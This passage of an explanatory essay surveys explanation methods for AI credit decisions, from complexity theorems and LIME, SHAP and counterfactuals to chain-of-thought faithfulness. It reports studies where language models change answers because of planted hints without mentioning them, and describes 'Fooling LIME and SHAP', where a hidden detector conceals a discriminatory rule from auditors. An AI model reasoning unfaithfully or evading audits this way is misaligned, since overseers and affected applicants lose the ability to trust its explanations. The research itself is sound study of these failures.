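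Suzuki and Wang prove a newer theorem that also takes the quality of the model into account. They show that four conditions cannot all hold together: the model works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is completely faithful, and the explanation is short. For each input, apart from small terms, their inequality is:

(length of the explanation) + (how improbable the model finds the right answer, in bits) ≥ (complexity of the right answer, given the question)

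A completely faithful explanation of a good model has to be long if the right answer is complex. Anyone with such an explanation can work out the probability the model assigns to each possible answer. They can use these probabilities to write the right answer in code, with shorter codes for more likely answers. The explanation and the code together describe the answer, so their combined length can't be less than that of its shortest description. A good model assigns the right answer a high probability, which makes the code short, so most of the length has to be in the explanation.

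This constrains chatbots and image generators, whose outputs are long, but hardly affects a credit model. "Refuse" takes almost nothing to describe, so the inequality holds however short the explanation is. Suzuki and Wang note that the theorem can also cover a model's internal workings if the internal values are counted as part of the output. But it concerns only complete faithfulness, and they leave the size of smaller, partial errors to future work. They also note that one can avoid the constraint by using a simpler model and accepting that it may perform worse.

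### Explanations grow with the number of inputs

Rao also examines how an explanation's length depends on the number of inputs for smooth models, in which a small change in an input can change the score only by a limited amount. Rao cuts the range of each input into steps, which divides the space of possible applicants into cells. The explanation then lists one score for each cell, and its errors shrink as the cells get smaller.

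A table with ten steps for each input has 100 cells for two inputs and a million for six. The fraud-detection model has 87 inputs, so its table would have 10⁸⁷ cells, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In general, the table's length grows like (L/δ)ᵈ log(L/δ), where d is the number of inputs, δ is the error the reader tolerates, and L is how steeply the score can change. Halving the tolerated error makes the table about four times as long with two inputs and about a thousand times as long with ten.

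This table is always sufficient but often unnecessary. A model that averages 87 inputs is smooth, and one line describes it exactly. Rao claims a matching minimum length for every smooth function, but the averaging model is a counterexample. The growth is unavoidable only for the most irregular smooth functions, in which the score can move slightly up or down in each cell independently of the others.

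Real data also vary less than the number of inputs would allow. Income, rent, savings and age tend to be correlated, so most of the 10⁸⁷ cells contain nobody. Rao shows that the relevant exponent is then the number of dimensions the data fill. If 1,000 inputs vary in only ten independent ways, the exponent is 10. But this result limits only the average error over the people in the data, so somebody with a rare combination, such as a high salary and no credit history because they have just moved to the country, may still get a badly wrong explanation.

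### Explaining one decision instead of the whole model

A refused applicant usually wants to know about one decision, and EU law also addresses the result for that person. A local explanation has to match the model only near a single case. Rao proves that, on average, the least error for local explanations is no greater than for a global one of the same length, because the global explanation can be reused for every case and one tailored to the case may do better.

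Rao also claims that local explanations can be much shorter, with a length that grows only with the logarithm of Lr/δ, where r is the radius of the neighbourhood. Rao proves this only for small neighbourhoods, where the score cannot vary by more than the tolerated error. For larger ones, Rao divides the neighbourhood into pieces and argues that a short program can return the right score for each piece without a list of the scores. But the program still needs those scores, and listing them brings back the exponential growth.

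In a neighbourhood that small, the short explanation is accurate but useless, because the applicant learns little more from it than that people almost identical to her got almost the same score. To learn why the bank refused her or what she could change, she needs information that also covers applicants whom the bank accepted.

A counterfactual explanation can be accurate in one line. "With €4,000 more income you would have got the loan" can be exactly right without conflicting with the complexity gap theorem, because it states one fact about the model and is not a substitute for it. Leaving out the rest of the model makes a short explanation false only if it is presented as covering what it leaves out.

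### An explanation can be 96% accurate and wrong for the person reading it

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan and a model refuses 2,000 of them. It refuses 1,600 because they have a low income and started their job recently. The other 400 do not fit that description, and it refuses them because they live in certain postcodes and the credit agency has few records about them. The bank publishes a summary: "We refuse applicants who have a low income and short employment."

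| Applicants | Model's decision | Decision according to the summary |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 others | approve | approve |
| 1,600 with low income and short employment | refuse | refuse |
| 400 with a listed postcode and a thin credit file | refuse | approve |

The summary matches the model's decision for 9,600 of the 10,000 applicants (96%). Most of those applicants got their loan and have no reason to ask for an explanation. Even a summary in which every applicant is approved would match 80% of the decisions. Among the 2,000 people who were refused, the published summary does not match the model's decision for 400 (20%).

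The summary also leaves out the postcode. An auditor would most want to see this part of the model, because where people live often correlates with their ethnicity. The auditor could read the summary and confirm the 96% without learning that the model uses postcodes.

*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) finds the same problem in explanations of single cases. An explanation that names a few features directs the reader to the cases that share them, but it can be wrong about those cases even when it is accurate on average over the whole neighbourhood of the case being explained. In the study's comparison, the ranking of methods by average accuracy differed from the ranking by accuracy on the cases that share the named features. LIME, a popular method that fits a simple formula to the model's outputs around one case, gained average accuracy by dropping the condition that prevents this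 failure.

Adding "or who live in one of these postcodes and have a thin credit file" would have made the bank's summary exact and only one clause and a list longer. The summary was wrong because whoever wrote it counted all errors equally and stopped at 96%. A procedure that minimises the number of errors for a given length tends to first drop the reasons that affect the fewest people. If those people belong to a minority, the explanation will be least accurate for those who may have the most reason to complain.

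The bank doesn't need the longer summary for individual letters. It can keep each letter short and correct by telling each of the 400 that their postcode and thin credit file led to the refusal, and each of the other 1,600 that their income and employment did.

### Does the law ask for the impossible?

Rao's regulatory impossibility theorem holds that no regulatory framework can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible explanation error. The argument has three steps:

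1. People can cope only with explanations up to a certain complexity, and an unrestricted model can exceed it by any amount.
2. By the complexity gap theorem, every explanation that people can interpret must then contain some error.
3. As the model gets more complex, this error stops being negligible.

The third step doesn't follow, because the result that Rao relies on shows only that the worst-case error is at least as large as the smallest possible change in a single output. That minimum doesn't grow with the complexity of the model. For a yes-or-no decision, it is one profile with the wrong answer, and for a score, it may be a difference in the last decimal place.

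A short explanation of a complex model can still be accurate for every real case. Suppose a model refuses everyone with an income under €30,000, but has a million random exceptions for combinations of facts that no living person has. The shortest program for this model has to contain the exceptions, so the model is very complex, but the one-line income rule is correct for every real applicant.

A weaker version of the theorem still holds. Models that resemble the coin-toss rule have no explanation that is both short and nearly right, so a law that allows every conceivable model cannot guarantee such an explanation for each one. Rao is also right that no model whose κ(δ) is greater than k can meet a rule that limits explanations to k bits and an error of δ.

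But a bank would struggle to use this as a defence. If it cannot find a good short explanation, it may not have searched well enough. Because nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, the bank generally cannot prove that no such explanation exists. It could do so only if the law prescribed a particular form, such as a decision tree with at most eight end points, because a computer can sometimes check every explanation of that form.

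Rao applies the argument to Article 13 of the AI Act, suggesting that requiring both interpretable output and accuracy may be contradictory for complex models. However, Article 13 requires that deployers be able to interpret a system's output, which they can do without a simplified copy that matches the system in every case. The ruling in CK's case likewise concerns one person's data, so an error about a different combination of facts would not make her explanation false. Rao proposes that rules state how much error is allowed.

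Completeness still conflicts with brevity when a decision has many small causes, such as 40 relevant facts. But the bank can give a short explanation without saying anything false. It can name four facts, say that they had the largest effect and how much of the score they account for, and add that 36 others also counted.

### Short explanations can still be incomprehensible

Suzuki and Wang assume only that an interpretable explanation must be short. This is enough for an impossibility proof, since an explanation that cannot be short cannot be interpretable. But a short explanation may not be interpretable. For example, one of the lender's rules could be identified exactly by a 14-character code that no applicant could use.

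*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) therefore divides the length of an explanation into two components. The structural component depends on how the explanation breaks the model into parts and puts them together. The other depends on the reader, and it grows as the meaning of those parts gets further from the concepts the reader already has. A credit analyst understands "high revolving utilisation", but the bank has to tell an applicant that this means using most of the limit on a credit card, which makes the explanation longer.

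Shared knowledge can also make an explanation shorter. Sarkar gives the example of an employee who says they were late because their bus was cancelled and they had to walk. This omits nearly everything that happened that morning, but the listener knows what buses are for and what "late" is compared with. Citing research on human explanation, Sarkar notes that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, and that they select a few causes from a possibly infinite number. Kolmogorov complexity does not measure shared knowledge, these contrasts or the selection of causes.

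### What happens when researchers measure both length and accuracy

Rao's definition of error compares only the outputs of the explanation and the model, so it is also open to Jacovi and Goldberg's objection that matching outputs don't prove that an explanation is faithful. In very small neural networks, researchers can go further by working out how the network produces its outputs and testing their account of that process.

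Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers, the type of network used in today's language models, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. The short explanation "it picks the largest number" therefore predicts almost every output, but it doesn't describe how the network finds that number.

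The researchers examined the networks' parameters and found that the networks gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller number, then copied the one that received the most. They turned this account into computer-assisted proofs that a network's accuracy is at least a certain percentage. A good account should make such a proof shorter, because it shows which cases need no separate check. The researchers tried 102 proof strategies and measured each proof's length by the number of calculations it required.

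| What the proof uses | Calculations | Accuracy that it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| No account of the process; it runs all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The division of the network into three pathways | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The full account of how the pathways work | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The full account, with two pathways simplified further | 2 million | 61.0% |

Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees, as the compression view predicts, but the loss was very uneven. Cutting the calculations by a factor of about four million lowered the guarantee by less than five percentage points, while a further cut by a factor of 16 lowered it by another 25.

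How much accuracy a short explanation loses also depends on how closely its simplifications match what the model does. Some short proofs treated the part of the network that directs attention as if it followed a single simple pattern. This was closer to the truth in some of the 151 networks than in others, and where it was closer, proofs of the same length gave better guarantees.

The percentages measure how much of the network's accuracy each proof could guarantee, not how accurate the explanation was. The networks were right 99.9% of the time regardless of the proof, but a proof with a 70% guarantee could not rule out errors in the other 30% of cases. Much of the gap between guaranteed and actual accuracy came from small irregularities with no apparent pattern. The researchers did not know how these combined, so they had to assume the worst case at every step, and the assumed errors grew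 far larger than the real ones. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such irregularities cancel out.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recognises compact proofs as a way to test the accuracy and simplicity of explanations of a model's inner causes, however those explanations were produced. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to compare competing explanations of networks that had learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier teams had studied such networks and described different algorithms, but Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee of accuracy from either description alone. They found structure that both teams had overlooked, and their new account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in a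 third of the time it takes to check every input. Both earlier accounts were about networks that gave the right answers, so correct outputs could not have shown which account was complete.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the description of a trained network can sometimes be shortened. The paper studies networks that add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 59. Earlier researchers could describe what went into one layer of 512 neurons and what came out, but to describe the layer itself they had to run it on every input. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron in effect calculates the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and that the layer adds up these areas. One formula for the total area can therefore replace the list of neurons, with an actual error of only 3% to 5%. Their short proof could only guarantee an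 upper limit of 48% to 70% on the error, which again shows that an explanation can be much more accurate than anyone can prove with a short proof.

Their formula also left out a second, much weaker pattern in the neurons. This pattern supports the right answer in just those cases where the main mechanism is weak, although it looked negligible at first. A summary that kept only the dominant pattern would have missed how the network handles its hardest cases, much as the bank's summary missed the 400 applicants.

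These networks perform tasks that can be described in a sentence, and none of them resembles a commercial credit model. Of the 151 networks that Yip and colleagues trained, 100 fully showed the basic pattern that the explanation depends on. But developers may be able to encourage such structure. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) uses rate-distortion theory to measure how far a network can be compressed before its performance suffers, and proposes a training method that produces highly compressible networks. Rao likewise recommends designing models to avoid unnecessary complexity. A bank that followed this advice would have to leave less out of its letter.

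## Do explanations computed after the decision give the real reasons?

LIME, Shapley values and counterfactual explanations, three of the best-known methods for explaining a finished scoring model, all use software to feed the model altered versions of a person's data and record how the output changes. Their results can accurately describe the model, but each method answers a narrower question than "Why did the bank refuse me?", and the bank usually chooses which narrower question to answer.

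### LIME

LIME comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It replaces the model with a simple formula that only has to be right near one person's data. For a refused loan applicant, the software:

1. makes several thousand variants of her data by changing entries at random;
2. runs the model on each variant and records the score;
3. gives each variant a weight, which shrinks as the variant gets less like her real data;
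4. fits a formula that multiplies a few features by coefficients and adds them up, so that it reproduces the scores of the heaviest variants best.

The formula's coefficients are the explanation. LIME chooses them to minimise the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over the variants, where f(z) is the model's score for a variant z and g(z) is the formula's score. The weight π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the variant's distance from the applicant and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. A variant at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one twice as far away has a weight of 0.02.

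Developers can learn a lot from explanations computed after the decision. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a program that classified texts as being about Christianity or atheism with 94% accuracy. The program turned out to rely on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were about atheism.

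A LIME explanation is true in the sense that its formula is the best fit to these variants, given these weights. It leaves out all but a few features, everything outside the neighbourhood, and any effect that depends on a combination of features. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a model can be so irregular, even near one case, that no such formula is faithful, and they suggest telling the user how well the formula fits. Suzuki and Wang add that LIME's first step, converting the data into yes-or-no features, sacrifices complete faithfulness by design.

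The explanation also depends on the method's settings. *ExpProof*, by Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), points out that if an applicant is far from the cut-off, all the variants near her may get the same decision, leaving no difference for the formula to explain. A second run can also give different coefficients because the variants are random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns about this and other sources of uncertainty.

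### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them to divide a model's score among its features and called the method SHAP.

Suppose the average credit score is 50 and an applicant with a low income and a new job scores 20. SHAP has to divide the difference of −30 between the two features. If the software knows only her income, the expected score is 40, and if it knows only how long she has had her job, it is 44. The effect of each feature depends on which one the software learns first, so SHAP averages over both orders:

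| Order | Effect of income | Effect of employment |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 40 − 50 = −10 | 20 − 40 = −20 |
| Employment first | 20 − 44 = −24 | 44 − 50 = −6 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −17 | −13 |

For n features, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the expected score given only the values of the features in the set S, and the sum runs over every set S that does not contain feature i. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With 87 features there are about 8 × 10²⁵ such sets for each feature, so software estimates the values from a sample or uses shortcuts for particular types of model.

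SHAP values always add up to the difference they explain, here −30, while LIME's coefficients may not. But SHAP values don't show joint effects, such as the one in Shanklin and colleagues' refusal notice. The low income alone takes off 10 points and the new job alone takes off 6. The other 14 come from the two together, and SHAP splits them equally between the two.

The result also depends on how the software fills in a feature whose value is withheld. Suppose a different model uses only the postcode, and gives 20 points to people in a poor district and 80 to people in a rich one. Half the applicants live in each district, and everybody in the poor district has a low income, while nobody in the rich one does. Take an applicant from the poor district. If the software estimates the withheld postcode from the income, as Lundberg and Lee's definition requires, income and postcode get −15 each,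 although the model never uses the income. If the software treats the features as independent, a common simplification, income gets 0 and postcode −30. These values match what the model uses, but to compute them the software has to score high earners in the poor district, who do not exist.

SHAP also compares the applicant with a reference group. For a model that adds up weighted features, each Shapley value under the independence assumption is the feature's coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the group's average. Suppose such a model deducts 10 points from every woman. A correct calculation gives gender a value of −5 in a woman's explanation if half the reference group are women, but 0 if the bank compares her only with other women.

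Lundberg and Lee prove that SHAP is the only method of its type with three desirable properties, including that the values add up to the score. This holds only after someone has chosen how to treat unknown features, and it doesn't show that readers can draw the conclusions they want from the values. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for neural networks and other fairly flexible models, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. A negative value for income therefore doesn't guarantee that a higher income would have raised the score. The theorem doesn't show how often such failures occur with real credit models.

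*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a small decision tree in which the feature with the largest Shapley value is irrelevant to the result, meaning that it belongs to no minimal set of facts that fixes the output whatever the other facts are. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of features. This can happen because Shapley values also average over people whose other facts differ from the applicant's, and the feature may matter for them. A refused applicant who reads that a feature had the largest effect will assume that it mattered in her own case, even if SHAP was never meant to find minimal sets. Sovrano and colleagues gave SHAP full marks for faithfulness, which looks too generous.

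### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactuals as a way to explain decisions without describing the model's logic. To produce one, the software searches for altered versions of an applicant's data that the model would accept, and reports the one closest to the original by some measure of distance.

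*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) shows that finding counterfactuals of the types it defines is generally intractable, except in restricted settings such as yes-or-no features. In practice, "the smallest change" often means the smallest change the software found, though the counterfactual can still be true.

*How should an explanation be?* (Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé, 2025) says that post-hoc explanations can never mimic a model perfectly, because they approximate it. This is usually true of a simplified rule or a LIME formula. But a counterfactual states only one fact about the model, so it can be completely true and still omit most of the reasons.

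Consider a scorecard that deducts fixed numbers of points. An applicant ends up 4 points short of the cut-off after these deductions:

| Fact about the applicant | Points deducted | Would she get the loan if only this were different? |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in a listed postcode | 9 | yes |
| Credit history under two years | 6 | yes |
| Heavy credit card use | 5 | yes |
| Income under €30,000 | 4 | yes |
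| Is a woman | 3 | no |

The bank writes, "With an income of €30,000 you would have got the loan." This is exactly true, but income accounts for only 4 of the 27 points she lost. Any one of three other changes would also have got her the loan, so the bank could have sent any of four true letters. In CK's case the Court of Justice thought that this kind of information could be transparent enough.

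Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which here would reveal the postcode but not the discrimination. Changing her gender alone would leave her one point short, and any larger set of changes that includes gender would be enough without it. Gender therefore appears in none of the minimal counterfactuals, although the model takes 3 points from every woman. Feature weights would show this deduction, unless the bank compares her only with other women.

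Counterfactuals are also less reliable as advice than they appear. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) lists conditions for the advice to work, including that the suggested change corresponds to something a person can do, that it affects nothing else in her life, and that the model stays the same. An applicant who moves to a better postcode may lose points because of her new rent, or the bank may have retrained the model by the time she reapplies.

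### A discriminatory model with innocent explanations

LIME and SHAP run the model on invented people, so a dishonest deployer can build a model that treats invented people differently from real ones. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how. Their best-known test used records of 6,172 defendants from Florida, collected to study COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. They combined three parts:

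- a racist rule, which labelled defendants high-risk if they were African American and low-risk otherwise;
- a harmless rule, which used only an invented feature unrelated to race;
- a detector, trained to tell real records from the random variants that LIME or SHAP produces.

The combined model applied the racist rule to records that looked real and the harmless rule to those that looked like variants. The researchers did the same with the share of white residents in 1,994 American communities and with the gender of 1,000 German loan applicants. For the loans, the harmless rule used the size of the repayments relative to income.

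| Data | LIME put the harmless feature first | SHAP no longer put the sensitive feature first | Decisions that matched the discriminatory rule (version built against SHAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Loan applicants | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The versions built against LIME matched the discriminatory rule in every case tested. For one defendant, the attack changed LIME's coefficient for race from −0.42 to 0 and its coefficient for the invented feature from 0 to 0.42.

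SHAP was harder to fool. When the harmless rule used two features instead of one, race was no longer ranked as the most important feature for only 67% of the defendants. According to the paper's introduction, neither method flagged the sensitive feature as important for any test case, but the paper's own SHAP results contradict this. The versions built to fool SHAP also applied the wrong rule to some real people, so they discriminated less consistently than their designers intended.

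*SHLIME* (2025) repeated the attack on the COMPAS data and tested combinations of LIME and SHAP, some of which detected the bias better. But resisting one attack does not make these methods safe. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), researchers have since proved that a deployer can disguise an unfair model from an auditor who relies on post-hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model, even when the model's predictions are public. The survey adds that this limits what such explanations can guarantee, but that they can still be useful in an audit.

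In the attack Slack and colleagues describe, the deployer has to commit deliberate fraud, and the detector built into the model is evidence of it. A deployer who only wants a convenient explanation can usually get one without changing the model.

### When the methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 21 (84%) said they often got conflicting explanations of the same prediction. They cared mainly about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the score.

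The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes produced rankings that ran in opposite directions. The methods agreed better on which five features mattered most, but the data had only seven features, so any two lists of five must share at least three. For a program that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs put the same word in the same position less than a tenth of the time. On images, LIME and SHAP ranked regions almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90, while two other methods that ranked single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

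Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Choosing by intuition favors plausible explanations. The study's widely quoted finding that 86% had no principled way of resolving disagreements comes from the 14 participants who had encountered conflicting explanations in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no answer, and two measured how well each explanation matched the model.

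In reply to these findings, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the good point that many of the methods compute different quantities, so it would be strange if they agreed. Disagreement is a warning only when two methods use the same output, the same reference point and the same treatment of unknown features. In the postcode example, −15 and 0 for income are both correct because they measure different quantities. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to such differences, including the treatment of correlated features, and looks for groups of cases in which the methods agree.

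Agreement between explanations doesn't prove that they are faithful either. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) finds that a single method's results vary with its settings, and warns that explanations that agree can all be wrong. The reply also works only for a reader who knows which quantity the explanation measures, which a letter that says "your income was the main reason" doesn't specify.

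### When the explainer and the reader want different things

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, turn this variety into an argument against relying on such explanations in law. A developer who is looking for errors can try several methods and learn something from each. They call this a cooperative context. A bank that has refused a loan is in an adversarial one, because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the refusal. Their argument runs as follows:

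1. A complicated model has no unique "true reason" for a decision, so there is no correct explanation against which to check the bank's.
2. The bank can influence the explanation through its choice of method, settings, reference data and model, and can defend many different choices as reasonable.
3. It has an incentive to choose an explanation that nobody can contest.
4. An examiner who can run the model should ignore the bank's explanation and test the model directly.

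Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual in a German credit dataset with 20 features. They conclude that in adversarial contexts these explanations are either trivial or harmful, since they can make an arbitrary decision look objective.

A lender can easily choose among true counterfactuals. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, describe a woman of 30 with an income of €25,000 and a temporary job, whom a lender refused. The model would have accepted an otherwise identical man with an income of €28,000. It would also have accepted a woman of 31 with an income of €26,000 and a permanent job. If the lender ranks counterfactuals by how few facts they change, the first ranks higher and reveals the use of gender. If it uses a standard measure of distance,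 the second ranks higher because its distance is 1.025, compared with 1.044 for the first. A lender can look at both results and then announce the measure that suits it.

Hinns and colleagues tested whether an auditor could detect such a choice from the usual measures of an explanation's quality, such as how small or realistic the changes are. Even auditors with full access to the procedure often couldn't, because honest explanations differed more from one another than from the selected ones. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) finds no clear guidelines for judging counterfactuals beyond checking that the change flips the result.

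The bank can also make its choice earlier, when it selects the model. Bordt and colleagues trained two types of model on the same medical data. The models' predictions agreed in 94% of cases, but SHAP could give quite different explanations for the same prediction. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) also finds that models with matching predictions can differ in their SHAP values. Different models should have different explanations, so this is not a fault in SHAP. But it lets a bank train many good models, keep one whose explanation looks harmless, and report that explanation honestly. *X Hacking* (2024) demonstrates such a search with software that trains and compares models automatically. The danger depends on which software is used. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues, 2026) tested two such packages on 28 datasets and found much less stable explanations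 among the near-best models from H2O than among those from AutoGluon.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each of several equally good models, stay the same across those models and avoid ties. Suppose income and rent rise together, and one model relies mainly on income while an equally good one relies mainly on rent. A faithful ranking has to put income first for one model and rent first for the other. Declaring a tie avoids the contradiction, but the bank used only one of the models, so a tie would give the person it refused the wrong answer.

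### Taking the choice away from the deployer

The best reply to Bordt and colleagues is that the deployer's freedom is indeed the problem, but the first step of their argument does not make it unsolvable. The scorecard above has no unique "main reason", but it does have a complete and true list of deductions. The ambiguity is in how to summarise that list. Once someone other than the deployer chooses the method, the settings and the reference group, the explanation becomes a claim about the model that is either right or wrong. Hinns and colleagues reach the same conclusion and recommend standard, reproducible procedures over attempts to detect selection afterwards.

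Yadav and colleagues show how a bank could prove that it followed such a procedure while keeping its model secret. The bank first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a string that reveals nothing about the model but prevents the bank from switching to another one unnoticed. With each decision, it sends a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof that it ran the agreed version of LIME correctly on the committed model. The bank and the customer each supply part of the random number from which the software generates the variants, so the bank can't keep redrawing until it gets an explanation it prefers. For neural networks and standard LIME, a proof took at most 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check.

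The proof guarantees that LIME was run correctly, but not that LIME is useful. In principle, a bank could commit to a model like Slack and colleagues', run LIME on it correctly, and send the customer a valid proof of an innocent-looking explanation. It could also choose a convenient model before committing. Cryptography prevents the bank from swapping models or adjusting settings from case to case, but outsiders still need to scrutinize the choices it makes beforehand.

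Another remedy is to let the affected person choose the question. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) proposes that people be able to query the model several times. In its example, a job applicant named Behm might suspect that he would have got the job with a better personality test result, and also that he would have got it if he had been of a different race, and he could ask about both. This fits Bilodeau and colleagues' finding that, for a clearly defined question, running the model repeatedly can work better than computing feature weights.

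People can only ask about what they suspect, however, and according to the proposal, many will not know where to look. A list of the data the system used would help. The form of the answer also matters. If the woman with the scorecard asks what would have happened to a man, she learns about the 3 points only if the bank gives the score rather than just "refused". But customers who pool enough of these scores could work out the bank's whole scorecard.

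## Does a language model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

A language model writes its chain of thought before it answers, which seems to remove the main weakness of explanations computed afterwards. Suppose a bank has a language model read each loan file. The model writes a page in ordinary language about one applicant's income, debts and payment record, and then recommends refusal. Nobody had to choose a reference group or a measure of distance to produce the page.

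There is also a technical reason to take written reasoning seriously. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. The model can do only a limited amount of calculation per token, so on a long problem it needs to write down intermediate results and use them later. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) applies this mainly to reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before answering. This training rewards the final result and shapes the written reasoning only through its effect on that result, much as it shapes the model's internal activations. When a user asks an ordinary model to think step by step, the written reasoning is subject to the same training pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of the model's output.

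However, the loan file is still part of the input when the model writes "refuse", so the model can base the decision directly on the file, in which case the page of reasoning has no effect. Researchers often treat the chain of thought as an explanation anyway. According to *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), an earlier version of the paper by Barez and colleagues, 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

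### Planting a hint in the question

One test checks whether the written reasoning mentions an influence that researchers introduced. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

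*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method of testing models with cues to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that cues could change models' answers without appearing in their written reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the omissions were not simply due to brevity.

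Young repeated the test with 498 questions on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the variation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in the earlier study. Young gives three likely reasons for the increase: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have been updated, and the new judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment.

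The choice of judge matters because deciding whether a chain "acknowledges" a hint requires judgment. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 decide whether the chain described the answer as depending on the hint. A second procedure searched for key phrases, such as "the professor believes", and passed unclear cases to three other models.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second procedure |
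|---|---|---|
| It had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A leaked answer key gives this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

In the professor's case, the chains nearly always contained the phrases, but Claude often found that the answer did not depend on them. A chain can mention the professor's opinion but then give other reasons for C, as if the agreement were a coincidence. A letter would mislead a refused applicant in the same way if it mentioned her postcode but gave her income as the reason.

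Some of the unacknowledged switches may also be due to chance, since any change to the wording can change a model's answer to a hard question. In a sixth version of the test, Young only reordered the options, and 186 of about 6,000 answers switched to the target. With the hint about an earlier conversation, only 650 did. If chance accounted for as many as 186 of those, excluding them would raise the acknowledgment rate from 36% to about 50%.

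Whether a model mentions a hint also depends on what the hint is. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that the reasoning models it compared did better than the ordinary ones. With the professor's hint, the reasoning model QwQ 32B scored 81.7% on the paper's combined measure and the ordinary Qwen 2.5 72B scored 43.9%.

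### Changing the reasoning

Researchers can also interfere with the chain and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this in four ways with a model of 175 billion parameters:

- They cut the reasoning short and asked for the answer at once.
- They inserted a mistake and had the model continue from there.
- They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots.
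- They reworded it.

In one algebra problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly worked out that 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Here the written steps clearly influenced the answer.

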